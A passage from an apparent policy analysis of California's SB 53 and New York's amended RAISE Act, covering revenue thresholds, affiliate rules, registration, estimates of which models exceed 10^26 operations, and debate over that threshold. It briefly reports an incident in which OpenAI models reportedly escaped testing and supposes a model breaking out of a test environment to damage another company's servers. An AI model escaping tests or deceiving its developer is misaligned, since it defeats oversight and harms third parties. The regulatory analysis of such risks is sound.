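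Responsibility for incidents is less clear. A frontier developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Someone might download a model, remove its safeguards and use the altered copy in a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. The original developer could argue that the copy was no longer its model, but nearly all of the weights would be the ones it published, and its release would have contributed to the harm. Reporting would be safer once the developer learned of the attack. If New York's attorney general then sued, a large developer could argue under the law that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

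### The $500 million test

A large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that loses money can still qualify. The revenue does not have to come from AI or from customers in California or New York. Neither legislature indexed the threshold to inflation.

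An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Neither law defines control. California's Corporations Code describes affiliates in nearly the same words and defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A court would probably use that definition.

The table assumes that each company has trained a frontier model.

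| Company | Revenue that counts | Large? |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing | None | No |
| A lab with $5 million in revenue, wholly owned by a conglomerate with $40 billion | $40.005 billion | Yes |
| A lab with $200 million in revenue, in which a huge cloud company has a 25 percent stake | $200 million, unless the cloud company controls it | Probably not |
| A firm whose revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in July, after $300 million in 2026 | $300 million until the end of 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

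The start-up could afford the roughly $380 million needed to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but money from investors is not revenue. Whether interest on that money counts is less certain, because neither law defines gross revenue. Tax rules often include interest in a business's gross receipts, while company accounts usually list it separately from revenue. At 4 percent interest, a start-up would need about $13 billion in the bank for interest alone to put it over the $500 million threshold for a large developer.

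If a conglomerate controls a lab, the conglomerate's revenue counts toward the lab's total even if none of it comes from AI. Revenue from the conglomerate's other subsidiaries counts too, because they are under common control with the lab. The lab is still the frontier developer and has the legal duties, and the conglomerate's revenue only affects which duties apply. A controlling person can also be an individual. If the same founder controls a lab and a car manufacturer, the manufacturer's revenue counts toward the lab's total.

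A 25 percent stake does not normally give an investor the power to direct a company. The cloud company could have that power if it could appoint most of the lab's directors or had a contract that let it set the lab's plans. Supplying the lab's computing would not seem to be enough, even if the lab depended on it. The lab's size also depends on the form of the deal. If the cloud company buys $400 million of the lab's shares, the lab's revenue stays at $200 million, but if it pays $400 million to license the lab's models, the revenue rises to $600 million and the lab becomes large the following year.

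The word "collectively" leaves unclear whether sales between affiliates count toward revenue. A parent company might earn $300 million from its customers and pay its own lab $250 million for access to a model. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million, but consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within a group, would show $300 million.

A firm that passes $500 million in revenue in July 2027 has almost six months before it counts as a large developer. If it releases its most capable model in August, it has to publish only the short transparency report, without any summary of risk assessments. On 1 January 2028 it needs a published framework, because neither law gives a newly large developer extra time. A company with revenue of about $499 million may not have final figures for the year by then, so it could be unsure whether it needs one.

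The test uses a company's total revenue for the previous calendar year. Technology companies often announce "annualized" revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company that sold $60 million in December would have annualized revenue of $720 million, but its calendar-year total could be far below $500 million if it started the year with almost no sales. A fall in revenue affects a company's status only the following year, so a company that earned $600 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028 would be large in 2028 but not in 2029.

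### From $100 million to $500 million

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test, but it instructed the attorney general to keep later definitions focused on "well-resourced" developers and not to add less well-resourced ones without new legislation.

To spare small startups, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue. By the time the bill passed in September, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million and divided developers into two groups.

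| Developer's annual revenue | 8 July text | Committee's proposal | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The act's findings do not explain the choice of $500 million. The second group probably made a higher figure easier to accept, because developers below it would still have some duties. Training costs may also have mattered. At late 2026 prices, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, nearly twice the annual revenue of a company at the committee's threshold. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 38 percent of its revenue on the same run and could more easily afford a compliance department.

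Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources when investors fund the training. A start-up that can raise $2 billion can probably afford to write a safety framework, even with little revenue.

California's Department of Technology is to recommend changes in its yearly review so that "frontier developer" covers companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced ones. It could therefore propose a test based on money raised or spent, or propose excluding companies that pass 10^26 operations long after the leading companies have moved to larger training runs.

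### Which duties apply to whom

The table combines SB 53 with New York's duties, which appear in the amendment and in the codified text at Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Gives the website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summarizes risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
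| Critical safety incidents | Reports them within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and alerts an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing more |
| Public statements | Must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its frontier models | Must not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework |
| Safety framework | None required | Writes, publishes and follows one, reviews it yearly, and explains material changes within 30 days |
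| Risks from internal use | None required | Sends the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers (California only) | Must not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers, and must tell them their rights | Runs an anonymous reporting channel and gives monthly updates on each investigation |
| Registration (New York only) | None required | Files a disclosure statement and pays part of the oversight office's costs |

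The basic report mostly contains information that a company would put on a product page. A developer can include the report in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The large developer's version is much more revealing because it describes how the company tested for catastrophic risk and what it found.

Large developers have more control over when they submit internal-use summaries in California, where they may choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state. In New York, the oversight office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider negotiating one.

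The civil penalties in SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, and in the RAISE Act also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but neither act provides a fine for it. California's attorney general might be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. In California, a whistleblower can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and the court can order the company to stop retaliating and pay the employee's legal fees.

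A large developer's main duties, which are the framework, the reports and the incident rules, apply only to its frontier models. Suppose a large developer has a general chatbot model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a coding model trained separately with 3 × 10^25. If the coding model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems, the company does not have to assess that risk under its framework or publish a report on the model. California encourages the company to report incidents involving such a model, but New York does not. The ban on misleading statements would not apply either, because both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. Only California's whistleblower rules cover the coding model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York has no such rules.

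### How the earlier bills chose developers

SB 1047 had no revenue test, so anyone who initially trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one beyond the second threshold, had the full set of duties.

The New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE Act (S6953-B) required a "large developer" to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. This condition added little, except for companies that only distilled other people's models, because an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than that by definition.

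The act had no equivalent of "initiated", so a company working on its first frontier model did not become a large developer until it finished training. This caused no gap in practice because the main duties applied before release.

| Company and model | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue, 2 × 10^26 operations costing $380 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
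| Company with $5 billion in revenue, same model | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Company with $5 billion in revenue, 1.1 × 10^26 operations costing $90 million | None | None | Full duties |

Morrison Foerster describes New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test as narrowing the group of companies with the heavier duties, which is right for the start-up in the first row. But if computing became cheap, the revenue test would cover some rich companies that the spending test would have missed, as in the last row.

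The original RAISE Act exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, including those outside New York, while SB 53 has no such exemption. "Gross revenues" could easily include tuition, research grants and a teaching hospital's income, which together exceed $500 million at many large universities. A private university that trained a frontier model for research could therefore be a large frontier developer under SB 53, with the same duties as a major AI company.

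Under the original RAISE Act, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the buyer became the large developer. New York's legislature dropped this rule with the rest of the original text, and SB 53 never had one. Under the current definitions, a buyer that acquires only the model has not trained anything, so it is not a frontier developer and does not have to report on how it uses the model. The seller remains a frontier developer even though it no longer has the model.

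If a company buys the whole lab, the lab is still the developer, and the new owner's revenue counts toward the lab's size from then on. The laws do not specify how to treat an affiliate that joined after the preceding calendar year ended. "Together with its affiliates" seems to mean the affiliates the lab has now, so a small lab would become a large developer on the day a company with enough revenue bought it.

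### Registration in New York

New York also keeps a register. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. Because the rule covers development, a large company training its first frontier model in New York must file before the model is ready to release.

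The statement must give the company's business names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and may have none. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

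The oversight office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be its deputy director and oversee the law's introduction. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes.

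A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. DIGIT can also collect the company's unpaid share of the costs. The law requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify whether they depend on revenue, the number of models or the number of companies.

The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without the required disclosure, but the act never defines that term. The term is a drafting slip and presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since nobody else has to file.

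DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. California has no such list. The list partly solves the problem of "null compliance" that Newsom's experts described, because it shows which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. But if a company is missing, a reader still cannot tell whether its revenue was too low, its models were too small, or it failed to register. Smaller frontier developers will not appear on the list.

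## Which models and companies exceed 10^26

Neither California nor New York publishes a list of the models its law covers, and New York's register will name only companies. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to rely on estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. By those estimates, xAI almost certainly passed 10^26 operations with Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year.

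### How outsiders estimate training compute

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of 3,731 AI models and has a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38 percent. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate training compute when the developer does not publish it.

The group prefers to calculate operations from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), as in the formula 6 × N × D. Meta published both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and there is little reason to doubt this estimate. Developers of closed models usually keep both numbers secret.

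The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of training × maximum speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company reveals that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's guide puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 percent, which gives between 7 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The lower range that Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates, 15 to 35 percent, gives between 3.5 × 10^25 and 8.1 × 10^25. So an outsider who knew the chips and the schedule still could not be sure whether the model exceeded 10^26.

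When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, using models with known compute, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The estimate tends to be too high for developers with unusually efficient methods, because the curve assumes ordinary efficiency.

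Epoch AI grades its records by how far off they might be. The table applies those grades to the 10^26 threshold.

| Grade | Possible error | Clearly below 10^26 if the estimate is | Clearly above 10^26 if the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Under 3.3 × 10^25 | Over 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Under 10^25 | Over 10^27 |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | Under 3.2 × 10^24 | Over 3.1 × 10^27 |

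Epoch AI expects the true value to fall within these limits 90% of the time. Most large closed models fall between the last two columns, so an estimate alone cannot establish whether they exceed 10^26.

### The models with estimates above the threshold

In 2024, while SB 1047 was still a proposal, Epoch AI believed that no model in its data had passed 10^26 operations and expected the first to do so that year or the next (Epoch AI, *Large-Scale AI Models*). The first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

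Epoch AI's list of large models from mid-2025 has two entries above 10^26. The figure for Grok 4 comes from a later overview.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Includes reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Not stated |
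| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | No grade given | Not stated |

The last column matters because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's documentation defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so the figures should include reinforcement learning. But its estimation guide also describes a separate column for fine-tuning compute, and none of the three estimates comes with a breakdown.

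This probably doesn't affect whether Grok 3 exceeds 10^26. If "high-precision" on the older list means the same as "confident", the model's true figure is very likely above 1.5 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning was also still a small part of xAI's training at that point. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3.

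Grok 4's figure of 5 × 10^26 operations is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on information about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from it, and warns that the company's statements are "often vague". To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, the chips would need to average 57 percent of their maximum speed at 16-bit precision. That is above the usual range, though training at 8-bit precision could explain it. At 40 percent, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

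A heavy share of reinforcement learning would lower the estimate further, since chips run less efficiently in that stage. If xAI divided the hours equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Epoch AI's midpoint assumptions of 25 percent utilization for pretraining and 12.5 percent for reinforcement learning give 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The total falls below the threshold, to 8.8 × 10^25, only if utilization was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range in both stages. Grok 4 is therefore very probably a frontier model, but its training compute may be less than five times the threshold.

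The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much weaker. Epoch AI reasoned that Anthropic had probably scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might have matched the size of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. It thought the figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below 10^26.

Other counts differ. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* puts three models above SB 53's thresholds, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI", while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts none above them. Brookings also describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That description was wrong by the time SB 53 became law, since xAI had released Grok 3 seven months earlier and even GPT-4, from 2023, was within a factor of five of the threshold. Brookings counts five to eight companies as covered, which is consistent with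 its count of no models only if those companies had begun training frontier models and not yet finished any.

No 2026 model appears in the table. In an overview that links to data from July 2026, Epoch AI still calls Grok 4 the largest known training run. Developers may have done larger runs since then without publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

All three models in the table are general chatbots, so they clearly meet the definition of a foundation model. Epoch AI also looked for very large models in biology, audio and game-playing and found none above even 10^25 operations. It suspected that three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, had passed 10^25 but gave no figures. As of mid-2025, then, the question of whether protein models and video generators count as foundation models was still hypothetical.

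### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan made the disclosure in the article on pretraining loss described earlier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN also quotes the article as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less".

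Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point publicly that day. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude. Labs usually keep these figures from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside for Anthropic, but he thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

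He clarified in a post on X, which backslashN links to and paraphrases, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, the disclosure would have been much less useful for applying SB 53.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not identify the ones below 10^26. "Most" could mean six models out of ten or nine out of ten. The disclosure covers only models released in 2026, so it excludes models that Anthropic uses only internally and does not directly contradict the estimate for Claude Opus 4.

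It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or to repeat parts of a training run. This could determine whether a model just below 10^26 is a frontier model, but it would not matter for a Claude model that used "considerably less" than that.

Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, thinks the wording allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10^26. He expects that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. These are an outsider's guesses, but the first guess fits the ordinary meaning of "most", which suggests that at least one model released in 2026 was not below 10^26.

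### What the disclosure does to other estimates

Nesov's revision of his own figures shows how much an outside estimate depends on numbers that nobody outside the company can check. He had assumed that a Claude Opus 4 model used about 650 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations by the 6 × N × D formula. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. To make the smaller model fit the profit margins he expected Anthropic to earn from running it, he also had to assume that the chips ran it less efficiently than he had thought.

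The disclosure casts most doubt on compute estimates based on a model's ability. Epoch AI inferred the compute for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from test scores or similar evidence, and those figures may be too high if OpenAI and Google also became more efficient. Epoch AI had already declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because it was newer than the models used for comparison and better methods would have made the result too large. The estimates for Llama use published parameter and token counts and do not depend on ability, while those for Grok rest mainly on hardware.

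Scaling down every other company's figures by the same amount would be a mistake. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he said the company does not have their figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some independent support for differences between labs. It reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspected xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had. If so, xAI may need more operations to reach the same ability, and a frontier model from xAI could get the same test score as a smaller model from Anthropic.

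Forecasts of how many models the laws would cover also look less certain. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For the middle figure, it assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If one of the leading developers kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26, the conservative figure now seems more plausible.

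However, Epoch AI counts models differently from the law. It treats all the versions a company makes from one training run as a single model, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one. If xAI made four specialized versions of Grok 4, Epoch AI would count one model, but SB 53 would cover all five, including the original, because the computing power used in the original run counts toward each version's total.

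### Covered companies with models below the line

A frontier developer's main duties apply only to its frontier models, so it can owe a report on one model but not on a more capable one that it trained with less compute. Anthropic could now be in this position. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, the company owes California a framework and incident reports for them, while several of its Opus models are outside those rules.

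Anthropic has published the same kind of information about models that may be below the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Nesov thinks was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, is more than 200 pages long. It covers tests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, and testing by outside groups including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A large frontier developer's transparency report would have to summarize much the same material.

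The system card calls Claude Opus 4.6 "a frontier model" in the ordinary sense of the phrase, not as an admission that it meets a legal definition. Its description of the training data and process doesn't state how many operations were used. Anthropic chose the safeguards under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by capability and applies whether or not a model passes a compute threshold. A company that publishes system cards voluntarily can shorten them or stop publishing them.

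A published safety framework can provide a little more evidence, depending on when and why the company wrote it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published frameworks or drafts before SB 53 became law, several of them to keep promises made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Those documents are not evidence that a company had trained a model above 10^26. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is better evidence because the company wrote it for SB 53 and published it in December 2025, days before the law took effect. The law requires only large frontier developers to publish such a framework, so Anthropic evidently expected to be one. That doesn't mean it treats every Claude model as a frontier model.

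### The evidence for each developer

The table gives the highest estimate for each company in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, with Grok 4 added from the later overview. The third column is a judgment based on all the evidence, including the disclosure.

| Developer | Highest estimate | Has it trained a model above 10^26? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Almost certainly | Yes, with SpaceX |
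| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Probably | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | Unclear | Yes |
| Microsoft | None | Unclear | Yes |
| Amazon | None | Unclear | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | Unclear | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | No good evidence | Probably not in 2025 |
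| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | No good evidence | Probably not in 2025 |

It is rarely difficult to tell whether a company meets the revenue threshold. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each take in well over $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned billions of dollars in 2025. Registration in New York would be good evidence that a company accepts its status under the law, but the deadline is 1 January 2027, so absence from the register before then is not evidence either way.

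**xAI** is the clearest case of a company that exceeds the compute threshold. Its AI revenue alone might once have left some doubt about whether it met the revenue test, but it is now part of SpaceX, and the affiliate rule counts the billions of dollars SpaceX earns each year from rocket launches and satellite internet.

The best direct evidence about **Anthropic** concerns its smaller models, and there is almost none about its largest. The case that Anthropic is covered rests on the word "most", the framework it wrote for SB 53, and a speculative estimate for a 2025 model. Nesov expects its next large training run to begin in January 2027 and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. A run that size would make Anthropic a frontier developer from the first day, whatever it had trained before.

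**OpenAI** had no model with an estimate above 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's list. GPT-4.5 came closest at 6.4 × 10^25, but that estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could easily be above 10^26. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 3.8 × 10^25. If both the report and the estimate are right, those models would have needed 6.2 × 10^25 operations of further training to reach the threshold.

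OpenAI had enough chips to exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilization, a tenth of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. OpenAI has therefore probably trained a model above the threshold, although most of a lab's chips may be used to serve customers or run experiments.

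One reported remark, however, suggests that the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident were below the 10^26 threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had left the incident, in which the models escaped testing, outside the rules. But he also said that Anthropic could not see other developers' training data, so he may have been inferring this or repeating what others had said.

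**Google** discloses very little. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, was estimated to have used about half of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and it lists Google among five companies that together hold about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It would be surprising if Google had not passed the threshold by the end of 2026. This is an inference from Google's resources, not a measurement, and people would have said the same about nearly all of Anthropic's leading models before December.

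**Meta** used to be the easiest company to assess because it published the parameter and training token counts for its open models. Llama 3.1 was well below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it, and by that estimate the model would have needed almost twice as many operations to reach the threshold. The list predates Meta's 2026 models, so it doesn't show whether Meta has since become a frontier developer.

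**Microsoft** and **Amazon** sell access to other companies' models and hold minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither activity makes them developers. Their status depends on the models they train themselves. In August 2025, Microsoft announced that it had trained one such model, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that cluster would take more than six months to reach 10^26 operations, so the model was probably below the threshold, though Microsoft has many more chips than that.

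Amazon's absence from the list is weaker evidence than Microsoft's. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance but not Amazon, and reviewed most others only briefly. It could have missed a large model in Amazon's Nova series if Amazon did not publish the parameter count and the model did not stand out on the leaderboards it searched.

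The **Chinese developers** for which good figures exist are far below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.0 × 10^24. Either company could increase its training compute thirtyfold and still be just under 10^26. Epoch AI's figures for ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei are between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25, but they are for models from mid-2025 or earlier.

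Kimi K2 can also be used to estimate the total for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. In the chart that BestHub reported, Kimi K2 accounts for 7.5 percent of the computing. If the percentages refer to operations, the total is about 4 × 10^25, so Composer 2.5 is not a frontier model even with every stage included. If they refer to chip time and Cursor's chips ran less efficiently than Moonshot's, the total is lower.

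Mistral is the only **European developer** with models on the list. The compute estimates for those models are imprecise, but a later model supports the view that Mistral was well below 10^26. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses 41 billion parameters on each token, so Mistral would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than 25 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. If Mistral passed the threshold, it might have only the lighter duties at first, depending on its revenue in the previous year.

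Companies that are on no list could also qualify. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A trading firm or an intelligence contractor with $190 million to spend on computing could train one for its own use, and outsiders would have no benchmark scores, parameter counts or product announcement to help them estimate its training compute.

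## Whether 10^26 is still the right line

Anthropic's disclosure that it used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models intensified a months-old dispute over that threshold. Some want to keep it. Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 and applying it only to large companies. Other proposals would select companies by their size or models by their abilities.

### Keeping 10^26

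A developer can work out before training whether a model will pass 10^26 operations, and at late 2026 rental prices that much computing costs about $190 million, so the threshold excludes nearly every small company. The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted for Representative Jay Obernolte, also uses 10^26, along with SB 53's three conditions for a foundation model and almost the same rule on later training. If it passed in that form, a company could use the same calculation for federal and state law.

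*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, defends SB 53's restraint. It argues that disclosure and incident reports leave room for experiment and give policymakers the information they need to write better rules later. This argument supports light duties more than any particular threshold, and the foundation lists the law's definition of a frontier model among its concerns.

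The main objection to 10^26 is still that better training methods let capable models stay below it. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier when it released them. Defenders can answer that the law is about the frontier, and that a model no better than one from 2025 is no longer at the frontier in 2027, but that defense works only if the leading models always use more than 10^26 operations.

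In 2025, the law firm Orrick raised the opposite concern, that more models could pass 10^26 as computing improves and investment continues, and the law could spread to companies it was not meant for. Both problems can occur at once because developers differ in efficiency.

The LessWrong user backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. That conclusion may be premature, because even 5 × 10^25 operations would occupy about 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. A state that wants to find such training runs would need a lower threshold, but it could still base that threshold on operations.

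### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, writing mainly for the federal government. Its proposed rules would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 training operations.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

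Anthropic says it based these thresholds on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It does not explain how it arrived at 10^25, but the case for a lower number was stronger after its December disclosure than it had been in June.

Companies can calculate whether a model crosses 10^25 as easily as whether it crosses 10^26, and many already have to do so for the EU's AI Act. The lower threshold would also settle some doubtful cases. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth are all between 5 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25, which leaves much less room for argument about whether they crossed 10^25 than about whether they crossed 10^26.

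A lower threshold of 10^25 operations would also go out of date. If better methods cut the operations needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year, dividing the threshold by ten would delay the problem by about two years. Some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were already trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computing in the future. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

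The proposal is less precise than SB 53 about what to count. Its section on scope does not mention reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or the revenue of affiliates. Anthropic has also described the scope in two ways. Under the proposal, a covered developer's six-monthly risk reports would discuss every model it offers to outsiders. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules apply "only to models" above 10^25 operations from companies of that size. If a covered developer offered outsiders a model of 5 × 10^24 operations, the proposal would include it in the risk report, but *Policy on the AI Exponential* seems to leave it out.

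A lower threshold in SB 53 would bring more models under its incident rules without changing what counts as an incident. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations breaks out of a test environment and does $5 million of damage to another company's servers without hurting anyone. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and property damage has to exceed $1 billion to count. Even with a lower threshold, the developer would have to report the breakout only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework keeps the injury condition. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops it, so any loss of control would count, but only for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

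### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed 10^25 threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. He argued that the rules would therefore burden smaller firms and independent developers with costs that established companies could absorb more easily.

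The EconoTimes account does not mention Anthropic's second condition, on revenue and spending. The table shows the difference this condition makes. Computing costs are based on an H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

| Developer's finances for the year | Its largest model | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million in revenue, $100 million spent on AI | 3 × 10^25 ($57 million) | No duties | No duties |
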